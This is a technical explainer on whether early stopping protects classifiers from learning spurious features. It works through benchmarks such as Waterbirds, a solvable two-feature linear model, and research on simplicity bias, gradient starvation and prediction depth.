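# Early stopping as a baseline against learning spurious features

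## Spurious features and what early stopping is meant to do about them

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. A model that relies on one can score well throughout development and then fail in use. Early stopping is the defence that takes the least effort. Developers save copies of the model as it trains, score each on held-out examples, and keep the best-scoring one, without changing the training method itself.

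The usual test case is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The model has to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards) from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a network can classify most of them correctly from either the bird or the background.

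The bird's appearance is a core feature, a property that predicts the label both in training and in use. The background is the spurious feature, and a model that relies on it has learned a shortcut. Data in which the spurious feature and the label correlate are confounded, and perfectly confounded if the correlation has no exceptions. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), which uses Waterbirds as its running example, separates correlations that exist in the world from correlations that sampling creates. Real waterbirds do spend more time near water, so even carefully collected pictures can be confounded. A photographer's signature that happened to appear only on the waterbird pictures would be an accident of sampling. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task, since the background would be the core feature if the task were to classify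 habitats.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formal version that splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, and during deployment it carries none. In Waterbirds, the background helps a network predict the label as long as the network reads the bird imperfectly, which it does for at least much of its training. Read strictly, though, the definition excludes this background, because a clear view of the bird is enough to determine the label.

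### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A group is the set of examples that share one combination of label and spurious attribute. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images in four groups, with these counts from *ExMap* (2024):

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

The 56 waterbirds on land and the 184 landbirds on water are the minority groups, in which the background points to the wrong label. (Anyone who looks these numbers up in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), by Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, will find land and water swapped, so that the 56 images appear as landbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues made the dataset, and their description is the one to follow.)

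Average accuracy almost completely hides how a model does on the minority groups. A rule that classifies by background alone gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right (95%), but it gets every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the model does worst on, and for this rule it is zero. Real networks do better than zero, but they still have the same weak spot as in 2019. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), a classifier was right on 97.3% of landbirds on land but only 56.5% of waterbirds on land.

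Three other benchmarks are common in this literature. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the label is hair colour (blond or dark) and the spurious attribute is gender, because 24.2% of the women in the training set are blond but only 2.0% of the men are. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 images.

MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, each labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word (nobody, no, never or nothing) in the second sentence, which is correlated with contradiction. The smallest group is the 1,521 pairs, out of 206,175, in which the second sentence contains a negation word but follows from the first.

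*WILDS* (2020) turned CivilComments into a benchmark. The label is whether a comment on an online article is toxic, and the spurious attribute is whether the comment mentions any of eight demographic identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. One version has a toxic and a non-toxic group for each identity, and its smallest group is toxic comments that mention a religion other than Christianity or Islam (520 of 133,782 test comments). A coarser version records only whether a comment mentions any identity, and its smallest group is toxic comments that mention none (12,731 of 269,038 training comments).

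The four datasets differ in how strongly the spurious attribute predicts the label. Only in Waterbirds does it nearly determine the label, matching it in 95% of cases. From the counts that Idrissi and colleagues report, about 7% of MultiNLI's second sentences contain a negation word, so the shortcut is of little use on the rest. In CelebA, most women and most men are not blond, so a model that knew only a person's gender would never have reason to answer "blond". In the coarse version of CivilComments, 16.4% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 7.9% of the others, which is a far weaker association than in Waterbirds. Because confounding is so much stronger in Waterbirds, there is no reason to expect results on it to carry over unchanged to the other three datasets.

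### Training, checkpoints and the stopping rule

Standard training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the weights θ that minimize the average loss over the n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), where the loss ℓ measures how wrong the model's output is on one example. Every example counts equally. In Waterbirds, the two minority groups together make up 5% of the training examples, and waterbirds on land make up just over 1%, so a model that relies on the background rather than the bird can still have a low average loss.

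Practitioners split their labelled data into training, validation and test sets. The optimizer fits the model's weights to the training set. Practitioners hold out the validation set to guide choices such as the learning rate or when to stop training, and use the test set only for the final performance estimate. Training runs in small steps, and one pass through the training set is called an epoch. At intervals, often once per epoch, the training program saves a copy of the current weights, called a checkpoint, and scores it on the validation set. Early stopping keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score.

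The simplest version of early stopping halts training the first time the validation score gets worse. Validation scores fluctuate, so a single drop means little, and most implementations set a patience, the number of evaluations without improvement that they allow before halting. If successive checkpoints score 80, 84, 83, 86, 85, 84 and 84, training with a patience of one halts at the 83 and keeps the checkpoint that scored 84, while training with a patience of three continues to the end of the list and keeps the one that scored 86. Halting early saves computation, but with computation to spare, one can train for longer and choose the best checkpoint afterwards. Idrissi and colleagues did this on Waterbirds, training for 360 epochs and then picking the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

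Much of the literature also uses "early stopping" to mean training for a small number of epochs fixed in advance, which is better called fixed-epoch stopping. In the experiments that Sagawa and colleagues label "early stopping", they train the image models for one epoch and the language model for three, without using validation scores to decide when to stop. In a separate comparison in the same paper, they choose the epoch by worst-group validation accuracy. The two procedures can give opposite results, because a preset number of epochs can end training at the worst point of a run as easily as at the best. *Just Train Twice* (2021) even uses a briefly trained model to find minority examples. It first trains a standard model for a limited number of epochs, because such a model is expected to rely on the shortcut, and then uses the model's mistakes to identify those examples. On Waterbirds,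 waterbirds on land made up about 1% of the training set but 19% of those mistakes.

### Why a shortcut is not ordinary overfitting

Early stopping is much older than the study of shortcuts, and its classical purpose is to limit how much a model fits noise. Any finite sample contains accidental patterns, such as a mislabelled image or a colour that three of the rarer birds happen to share. A flexible model learns the broad regularities and then, given enough steps, the accidental patterns too, so its error on new data falls for a while and then rises.

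The theory compares the real training run with the same procedure run on unlimited data from the same source. After t steps, the real model's error has two components. The first is how far the unlimited-data run still is from the best possible predictor, which shrinks as t grows. The second is how far the real run has drifted from the unlimited-data run because its sample is finite, which grows with t. A good stopping time balances the two.

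The drift term does not include the effect of a shortcut. Even with unlimited images generated the same way as Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds would still be on water, and the best predictor for those images would rely on the background whenever the bird was hard to make out. Training therefore moves the model toward the wrong predictor, and a larger sample from the same source only makes it reach that predictor more reliably.

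In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) distinguish overfitting from shortcut learning by where a decision rule fails. A rule built on overfitting features works on the training data but fails on new data from the same distribution. A shortcut works on both and fails only when the distribution changes. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original layout, since the moons were smaller, so testing on that layout could not show whether a network was using location, shape or pixel count.

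A validation set split at random from the training data also fails to expose the shortcut, and it can even favor a model that relies on it. Tanaka and colleagues trained models to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on an optimization problem, given numerical features of the problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the values while preserving their order doesn't change which algorithm does better, but it does change many of the features. A model using all the features reached an R² (the share of variation that its predictions account for) of 0.85 on ordinary held-out problems and 0.23 on stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 on both. Ordinary validation would therefore have selected the model using all the features, even though it did worse on the stretched problems.

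Overfitting plays a secondary role. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied models large enough to fit every training example. On synthetic data in which the spurious feature was much less noisy than the core feature, the large models used the spurious feature for the majority and memorized the minority examples one by one. Their training error was zero in every group, but their test error on the worst group levelled off at around 55%, against 28.5% for the best small model. With the spurious feature replaced by noise, increasing model size no longer did harm. These runs gave the minority groups extra weight, unlike standard training, so they show that memorization can make reweighting ineffective, as well as keep the training loss from revealing that a model relies on a spurious feature.

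Stopping before a model starts to memorize its training data does not always keep it from relying on a shortcut. After one epoch, the Waterbirds model of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues had a worst-group accuracy of 7.1% on the training images and 6.7% on the test images. It had hardly overfitted, yet it misclassified nearly every bird in that group. The same kind of model trained for 300 epochs reached a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on the test images.

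Early stopping can exploit the fact that networks learn some features sooner than others. If a network learns the core feature first, there may be a period in training when it already uses the bird but does not yet rely on the background. Early stopping is meant to keep a checkpoint from that period.

Sometimes no good checkpoint exists. Idrissi and colleagues give a linear example in which the core feature alone separates the classes almost perfectly, but the spurious feature has four times the scale, so the model learns it much faster. They selected the best iteration of standard training by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Even that model relied on the spurious feature to classify the majority examples and memorized the minority ones.

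Even if training produces a good checkpoint, whether early stopping selects it depends on the mix of images in the validation set. Suppose one checkpoint uses only the background, and another uses only the bird and is right 90% of the time in every group. On validation images with Waterbirds' training proportions, the background checkpoint is 95% accurate and the bird checkpoint 90%, so the background checkpoint would be chosen. On images where each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, the background checkpoint's accuracy falls to 50%, while the bird checkpoint's stays at 90%. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues balanced their validation set in this way, and they warn that one made by randomly dividing the available data would be skewed like the training set.

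## A worked example: when a good checkpoint exists and when none does

A single training run of a linear model with two inputs can produce both the background checkpoint and the bird checkpoint imagined above. The model's equations have an exact solution, so every loss and accuracy below can be computed instead of estimated. Small changes to the model produce a run with no good checkpoint, or one whose good checkpoints come only after a long stretch of bad ones.

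### The model

Each example has a label y, a core attribute and a spurious attribute, each equal to +1 or −1. The core attribute equals y with probability 0.90. The spurious attribute equals y with probability 0.95 in training and 0.5 in a balanced validation set. The two attributes are independent given y.

Since the label and both attributes are ±1, the correlation between the core attribute and the label is r_c = 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.8. For the spurious attribute, it is r_s = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 in training and 0 in the balanced data. The average product of the two attributes is r_c·r_s, which is 0.72 in training. When the attributes disagree in the training data, the spurious attribute is right about 68% of the time, so the most accurate classifier for those data follows the spurious attribute.

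The model's inputs are the attributes a_c and a_s multiplied by scales g_c and g_s. A large scale represents whatever makes a feature easy to pick up, such as a background that fills most of the picture. With weights w_c and w_s, the output is f = w_c·g_c·a_c + w_s·g_s·a_s. Merging each weight with its scale into an effective weight b_i = g_i·w_i simplifies this to f = b_c·a_c + b_s·a_s.

Training starts from zero weights and reduces half the mean squared error, L = ½E[(y − f)²], where E is the average over the data. It follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, use the same loss and starting point. Under gradient flow each weight changes at a rate equal to the average product of the error and that weight's input:

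dw_i/dt = E[(y − f)·g_i·a_i] = g_i(r_i − (Sb)_i)

Here S is the 2×2 matrix of average products between attributes, with ones on the diagonal and r_c·r_s off it. Multiplying both sides by g_i gives the speed of the effective weight:

db_i/dt = g_i²(r_i − (Sb)_i)

At the start, b is zero, so the initial speed is g_i²·r_i. The scale g_i is squared because a larger input both increases the gradient and makes a given change in the weight affect the output more.

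Training ends when both brackets are zero. That condition doesn't depend on the scales, so they affect the path of training but not the final effective weights. With correlations of 0.8 and 0.9, these weights are 0.316 for the core attribute and 0.673 for the spurious one.

Expanding the square gives the loss on confounded data, and setting r_s to zero gives the loss on balanced data:

L_confounded = ½(1 − 2r_c·b_c − 2r_s·b_s + b_c² + b_s² + 2r_c·r_s·b_c·b_s)

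L_balanced = ½(1 − 2r_c·b_c + b_c² + b_s²)

Both are 0.5 for the untrained model. On balanced data, any weight on the spurious attribute only adds to the loss.

The predicted class is the sign of f, so when the attributes disagree, the one with the larger effective weight determines the prediction. While the core weight is larger, the model matches the bird checkpoint's 90% accuracy in every group. Once the spurious weight is larger, the model performs like the background checkpoint and gets every minority example wrong.

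### Setting 1: the core feature comes first

Let g_c² = 10 and g_s² = 1. The core weight starts at a speed of 8 and the spurious weight at 0.9. The solution is

b_c(t) = 0.316 − 0.779e^(−10.54t) + 0.463e^(−0.457t)

b_s(t) = 0.673 − 0.059e^(−10.54t) − 0.614e^(−0.457t)

The rates 10.54 and 0.457 are eigenvalues of the matrix that multiplies b in the equation of motion. The fast rate governs the early rise of the core weight, and the slow one governs the later shift toward the spurious attribute. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (2026) starts from the same property of linear models, that eigenvalues computed from the inputs set how fast training fits each direction.

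| Time t | Core weight | Spurious weight | Confounded loss | Balanced loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.27 | 0.680 | 0.127 | 0.143 | 0.195 |
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.284 | 0.108 | 0.239 |
| 2.42 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.081 | 0.345 |
| End | 0.316 | 0.673 | 0.071 | 0.524 |

Balanced validation loss reaches its minimum of about 0.195 at t ≈ 0.27, close to 0.18, the lowest loss possible with weight on the core attribute alone. The balanced loss then rises and ends slightly above the untrained model's.

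Confounded validation loss falls from 0.143 to 0.071 over the same period. It cannot rise because, with unlimited training data, it equals the training loss, which gradient flow never increases. Early stopping on a confounded validation set therefore keeps the last checkpoint, however long training runs.

Accuracy changes only once, when the spurious weight overtakes the core weight at t ≈ 2.42. Minority accuracy then drops from 90% to 0%, while accuracy on data like the training set rises from 90% to 95%. A developer with only confounded validation data would see this as an improvement. Balanced accuracy would show the drop, but it stays at 90% until then, so only the loss shows the spurious weight growing before the drop.

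The gap between the two weights is a constant plus two exponentials, so it can be zero at most twice. It is zero at t = 0, which means the weights can cross at most once after that. Because the spurious weight is larger at the end, the core weight leads for a while exactly when it grows faster at the start. With these correlations, that requires g_c² to be more than 1.125 times g_s², far less than a tenfold advantage in squared scale.

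### Setting 2: the spurious feature comes first

When the scales are swapped, so that g_c² = 1 and g_s² = 10, the spurious weight starts at a speed of 9, compared with 0.8 for the core weight, and it leads throughout. Minority accuracy is 0% at every point in the run.

Balanced loss still dips at the beginning. The small core weight lowers the loss by about 0.64t, while the spurious weight raises it by about 40.5t². The loss reaches a minimum of about 0.4975 at t ≈ 0.008, which would be step 8 of gradient descent with steps of 0.001. It then climbs to about 0.755 before settling at 0.524, the same value as in setting 1.

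Early stopping on the balanced set thus returns a nearly untrained model, in which the spurious weight is already about 11 times the core weight. This was the best checkpoint available, and its loss is only half a percent below the untrained model's, which is a warning that training produced nothing better. With a confounded validation set, there would be no such warning, because early stopping would select the last checkpoint, with a validation loss of 0.071 and an accuracy of 95%.

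### Setting 3: the spurious feature comes first, but the core feature is always right

Suppose the scales stay swapped but the core attribute always equals the label, so that r_c = 1. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) uses such data in its simplest task, where the core input is the label itself and the spurious input takes two values. The final weights are now 1 for the core attribute and 0 for the spurious one, because the spurious attribute adds nothing once the core attribute is known.

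The spurious weight still starts faster, at 9 against 1. Balanced loss dips to 0.494 at t ≈ 0.013, rises to about 0.68 at t ≈ 0.3 and then falls to zero. The core weight overtakes the spurious weight at t ≈ 3.25, when minority accuracy jumps from 0% to 100%. The remaining error on the minority examples drives the recovery, which is slow because those examples are only 5% of the data.

A rule with short patience stops while the loss is rising and returns the checkpoint from the early dip. With steps of 0.001, the dip comes at about step 13, and the loss does not fall below it again until about step 1,310. Minority accuracy works no better as a guide, since it stays at zero until about step 3,250. A confounded validation set, usually a problem, causes none here because its loss also falls to zero and is lowest at the end.

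*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) found the same order of events in a solvable linear model with many inputs. In its example, the spurious feature alone classified 90% of the samples correctly. The model first aligned almost perfectly with that feature, then turned from it toward the true rule. The paper's formulas give a time constant of about 0.12 for the first phase and 20 for the second, so the correction is much slower.

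Validation loss can also fall, rise and fall again when there is no shortcut. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, attribute this pattern to features that are informative but slow to learn. They warn that stopping after a few epochs without improvement is likely to end training before the second descent. In their image-classifier experiments, stopping early did harm only when there was a moderate amount of label noise. With little noise there was no second descent, and with a lot of noise the first descent was better.

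Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, trace the rise and second fall to features at different scales, which training fits at different times. They remove this pattern by adjusting the step size for each feature. Setting both scales to 1 does the same here. The core weight then leads from the start, and the balanced loss is (e^(−0.2t) + e^(−3.8t))/4, which only falls. The same change would not help in setting 2, where the spurious weight would still grow faster at first, at a rate of 0.9 against 0.8 for the core weight. In a deep network, the core and spurious features are also not separate inputs with their own step sizes. Heckel and Yilmaz adjusted the step sizes of whole layers instead.

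Stopping early is also a form of regularization, which here favours the shortcut. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights to the mean squared error. Ali and colleagues show that gradient flow stopped at time t behaves much like ridge regression with λ = 1/t. In setting 3, the ridge solution gives the spurious attribute the larger weight whenever λ is above 0.2375, which corresponds to stopping before t ≈ 4.2. The actual crossing, at t = 3.25, is fairly close to this estimate.

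Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a more general version for labels that depend only on the core feature, apart from independent noise. They replace an example's core feature with an unrelated one and measure how strongly the model's output still varies with the original label. The expected value of this measure is zero for unregularized linear regression and positive with a ridge penalty.

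The recovery takes much longer when there are fewer minority examples. The crossing comes at t ≈ 3.25 if they make up 5% of the training data, but at t ≈ 16.4 if they make up 1%. If there are none, the two attributes are identical in training, so the recovery never happens. The weights then stop at 1/11 for the core attribute and 10/11 for the spurious one, in proportion to the attributes' squared scales.

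The three runs compare as follows.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core attribute matches label | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Squared scale, core / spurious | 10 / 1 | 1 / 10 | 1 / 10 |
| Initial speed, core / spurious | 8 / 0.9 | 0.8 / 9 | 1 / 9 |
| Lowest balanced loss | 0.195 at t ≈ 0.27 | 0.4975 at t ≈ 0.008 | 0 at the end |
| Final balanced loss | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0 |
| Final confounded loss | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0 |
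| Minority accuracy | 90%, then 0% from t ≈ 2.42 | 0% throughout | 0%, then 100% from t ≈ 3.25 |

The initial speeds separate setting 1 from the other two, but distinguishing setting 2 from setting 3 requires knowing whether the core feature determines the label. With a real network, the developer doesn't know the feature scales in advance, so which feature the network learns first has to be determined empirically.

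### What the model omits

The model assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out the classical reason to stop early, which is the error from fitting a finite sample. In Heckel and Yilmaz's analysis, that error is proportional to 1/n for n examples, so it vanishes here, but it can matter a great deal in practice. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that the best stopping time in that setting is finite and depends on the sample size. For classification with randomly flipped labels, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini's *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) proves that a linear classifier that fits every training label can need exponentially more samples than an early-stopped one to reach the same excess error.

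Finite samples also weaken the result that a confounded validation set does no harm in setting 3. Bombari and Mondelli show that the ridge penalty with the lowest test loss on confounded data lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is positive and increasing. Since early stopping acts much like a ridge penalty, a developer who tunes the stopping time on confounded data should expect some of the same reliance.

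The worked example also leaves out memorization, because a model with two weights cannot store individual examples. Idrissi and colleagues' linear example, which produced no good checkpoint, resembles setting 3 but adds 1,200 noise inputs at five times the spurious feature's scale. Once a model has used such inputs to memorize the minority examples, it no longer makes the errors that drive the recovery in setting 3.

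The squared loss also matters, since most classifiers train on cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the margin grows on examples the model already gets right. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model on nearly the same data as setting 3. The core input was the label itself, and the shortcut matched it 90% of the time at ten times the scale. They added 298 noise inputs and used 1,000 training examples. With squared loss, unlimited data and no noise inputs, the core weight would take the lead at t ≈ 1.63. After 50,000 epochs, their model was still below chance on test data with the shortcut's correlation reversed. It was about 90% accurate where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% accurate where it did not, although it fitted every training example.

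The model had fewer weights than training examples, so overparameterization cannot be the explanation. With separable data, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the classifier with the largest margin for a given size of weights. Puli and colleagues prove that, with a strong enough shortcut and enough noise inputs, this classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature. Squared loss is lowest when every example has a margin of exactly 1. Puli and colleagues also prove that when examples outnumber inputs, only a classifier that uses the core feature alone can have equal margins on all examples. A model trained with squared loss on the same 1,000 examples would therefore eventually have recovered, so the recovery in setting 3 is a poor guide to ordinary classifiers.

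Cross-entropy can also let one feature permanently block another. Examples that the fast feature already classifies confidently contribute little to the gradient, leaving little signal for learning anything else. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) defines the effect as strengthening one feature and thereby lowering the trained network's response to another. The two-feature model shows a milder form in setting 2, where the growing spurious weight cuts the pull on the core weight from 0.8 to about 0.1, but the scales don't affect the final weights. In one of the paper's experiments, a small network ignored a useful second feature as soon as the first could separate the classes by a narrow margin, and it still ignored the second feature after longer training.

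Finally, a network has to construct its features, whereas a linear model is given them. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer network trained on data whose core feature was whether two inputs differ, a rule that no linear model can express. The spurious feature was a single input. The network was trained with cross-entropy, and it saw fresh examples at every step, which rules out memorization. When the spurious correlation was strong enough, minority accuracy was close to zero at the point where the network would have learned the core rule without the shortcut. The spurious feature grew first, and once it was large it suppressed the growth of the core feature.

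With a weaker correlation, their simulations look more like setting 3. The core feature eventually overtook the spurious one, and the network learned to classify both majority and minority examples correctly. In their simplified one-neuron calculation, with an initial core strength of 0.01, the crossing time rises from about 18 to about 59 as the minority share falls from 5% to 1%. However, the spurious feature survived in separate neurons from those that had learned the core rule, whereas in setting 3 it faded to zero.

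## Judging which feature a network will learn first

In the two-feature model, each feature started at a speed equal to its squared scale times its correlation with the label. Analyses of neural networks arrive at much the same product. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, studied two-layer networks, which behave almost like linear models in their first steps. Write p for the share of training examples on which the core and spurious features agree. With two equally common classes and a core feature that always matches the label, their formulas imply that the spurious feature grows faster at first if

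(2p − 1)·‖v_s‖² > ‖v_c‖²

Here ‖v_s‖ and ‖v_c‖ are the sizes of the two features in the input, and 2p − 1 is the spurious feature's correlation with the label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) derives the same inequality for very wide networks, with an unspecified "strength" for each feature in place of its squared size. In Waterbirds p is 0.95, so the network learns the background before the bird if the background is more than 1.11 times as strong.

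Anyone with group labels can calculate how well a spurious feature correlates with the class label. The feature's strength is harder to measure, because it depends on the network as well as the data, and no one can judge it by looking at an image.

### What makes a feature strong

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn features that are simple to compute before complex ones, and often keep relying on the simple ones, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, measured it on artificial data whose complexity they could set exactly. Each example is a string of +1s and −1s. In one version, the core feature is the product of ten particular entries (a parity), and the spurious feature is the product of four others. Knowing only some of the entries doesn't help predict a parity, since even nine of the ten leave the product equally likely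 to be +1 or −1.

In their calculation, lengthening a parity by one entry cuts its initial gradient by a factor of roughly √n, where n is the length of the string. Correlation has a much weaker effect. Raising p from 0.75 to 0.95 increases the spurious feature's initial gradient by a factor of only 1.8.

Qiu and colleagues then trained a two-layer network on fresh examples and counted the epochs until it had learned the core feature. The simpler the spurious feature, the longer this took, and even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one caused a delay. The agreement share made little difference up to about 0.8, but above that the training time rose steeply.

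How much of the input a feature takes up also affects how early a network learns it. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied this using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the data. If the kernel stays constant during training, as it does in the limit of infinite width, the remaining error along each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt) under squared loss, where η is the learning rate, λ the pattern's eigenvalue and t the training time. Lim and colleagues call a feature available if labels based on it align with the patterns that have large eigenvalues. When they enlarged a shortcut patch in the corner of handwritten digits from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels, its availability rose.

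Availability in a pretrained image network was higher for the shortcut than for the true label on Waterbirds and CelebA. This comparison is weaker evidence because the "shortcut label" was constructed by hand after the network's test predictions had been inspected.

Pretraining can change the order in which a network learns features by supplying the core feature before training starts. Qiu and colleagues report that on Waterbirds, a network starting from random weights failed to learn the birds at all, while one pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, relied little on the background throughout. A pretrained network often represents the core feature well enough from the start that a linear classifier can extract it from the last layer.

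Even so, pretraining does not guarantee which feature a network learns first, and results on Waterbirds differ. Fazla and Hashemi trained a ResNet-50 (a standard image network) and showed it the bird and the background from landbird pictures separately. Its output for the background levelled off much sooner than its output for the bird. The one-epoch model of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, which had a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%, also seems to have learned the background first. Knowing the dataset is therefore not enough to predict the order.

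### Prediction depth

*Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) estimates difficulty from a network's activations. At each layer, the method classifies an example using the labels of the training examples with the most similar activations. The example's prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this nearest-neighbour prediction no longer changes. Predictions for harder examples settle in later layers, so the average depth over a dataset indicates how hard the task is for that network.

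They call a spurious feature harmful if breaking its correlation with the label would make the training task harder for the model, and benign otherwise. To test the idea, they placed one small image above another, using the top one as the spurious feature and the bottom one as the core feature. The two agreed in every training example. After training a network on each combination, they blanked out the top image and measured accuracy on the bottom one.

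| Spurious image (mean depth) | Core image (mean depth) | Ordinary validation accuracy | Accuracy on core image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane or car (6.8) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Coat or dress (3.9) | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Airplane or car (6.8) | Japanese character (5.0) | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | Japanese character (5.0) | 99.97% | 50.48% |
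| Airplane or car (6.8) | Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 99.74% | 99.50% |
| Japanese character with white patch (1.1) | Digit 0 or 1 (2.2) | 99.97% | 68.78% |

The spurious feature did harm exactly when it had the lower depth, although the last row varied by about 20 points between runs. Ordinary validation accuracy was near 100% throughout, and perhaps slightly higher for the models that had learned the shortcut. The blanking test is fairly lenient, however, because a network that uses both images could do well with the top one missing and still go wrong when the two conflict.

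The same method can give an early warning in a real training run. Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, where many of the patients were already being treated with a chest drain. After one epoch, a conspicuous group of images already had prediction depths in the early layers, and heat maps showed those layers responding to drains and other irrelevant marks. When training ended, the network's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks sick patients above healthy ones, was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.74 for patients without one. Such a group is suspicious only if the task should be difficult, because in an easy task the core feature would produce one too.

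Difficulty also depends on the architecture. Murali and colleagues give the example of a white patch whose position reveals whether a digit is even or odd. A fully connected network learns the position, but a network that ignores the order of the image's pieces cannot, so the patch is harmless to it.

### Why the first feature keeps its lead

Under cross-entropy, examples that one feature already classifies well provide little gradient for learning other features. This is called gradient starvation, and Qiu and colleagues calculate how much it slows learning. Suppose a network has learned only the spurious feature, which matches the label in 95% of training examples (p = 0.95). It minimizes its loss by predicting the label that feature indicates with 95% confidence. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit then has magnitude 0.05 for each majority example, where the feature matches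 the label, and 0.95 for each minority example, where it doesn't.

Averaged over the data, the pull toward the core feature is 2p(1 − p), or 0.095 at p = 0.95, and half of it comes from the 5% of examples in the minority. Without the spurious correlation it would be 0.5, so the network learns the core feature at 4p(1 − p) = 0.19 times the normal speed, or about five times slower. The factor is 0.64 at p = 0.8 but 0.04 at p = 0.99, a 25-fold slowdown. This fits the observed steep rise in training time. The calculation assumes that the rest of the network contributes nothing yet, and the slowdown eases as the core feature grows.

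Cross-entropy's bias towards large margins also favours the shortcut, because it leads to the classifier that reaches a margin of 1 on every example with the smallest weights. Suppose the data of Puli and colleagues, with a shortcut ten times as large as the core input, has 2,000 noise inputs and only five minority examples.

Using the core feature alone takes a weight of 1. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut gives every majority example the same margin of 1, but leaves the five minority examples at −1. The classifier can raise those five to 1 by adding small weights that match their individual noise. Noise in 2,000 dimensions hardly overlaps between examples, so this changes the other margins by only about 0.1. The squared weights total about 0.02, half for the shortcut and half for the noise, compared with 1 for the core feature. Even with a small increase to cover the changes in the other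 margins, using the shortcut and memorizing the exceptions requires a much smaller total. Puli and colleagues' proof relies on this trade-off.

Lim and colleagues argue that margins are only part of the explanation. They analysed linear networks on clustered data, with large clusters for the majority groups and small ones for the minority groups. If the cluster centres are at right angles and one unit from the origin, a cluster holding a share π of the data gets a weight of π/(σ² + π) under squared loss, where σ² is the average spread within clusters. With σ² = 0.1, a majority cluster with 47.5% of the data has a weight of 0.83, and a minority cluster with 2.5% has a weight of 0.20. With no spread, both weights are 1. A strong penalty on large outputs brings the cross-entropy solution close to the squared-loss one, so controlling the margin does not remove the shortcut.

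The two results are compatible because they use different data. Puli and colleagues' core input has no noise, so a model doesn't need the shortcut. In Lim and colleagues' clusters the core feature is noisy, and using the shortcut improves predictions on the training distribution. Setting 3 of the worked example differed from setting 2 in the same way.

### When the core feature catches up

If the spurious feature comes first, a good checkpoint can still appear later. The studies seem to disagree on whether it does.

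| Study | Training data | Does the core feature catch up? |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Fresh examples, minority as small as 1% | Yes |
| Qiu and colleagues | 20,000 fixed examples, parity task | Not in many runs |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar, theorem | Fresh examples, minority share shrinking toward zero | Not in the time it would need without the shortcut |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar, simulations | Fresh examples, larger constant minority share | Yes |
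| Li and colleagues | Coloured digits | Yes |
| Puli and colleagues | 1,000 fixed examples, about 10% minority | Not after 50,000 epochs |
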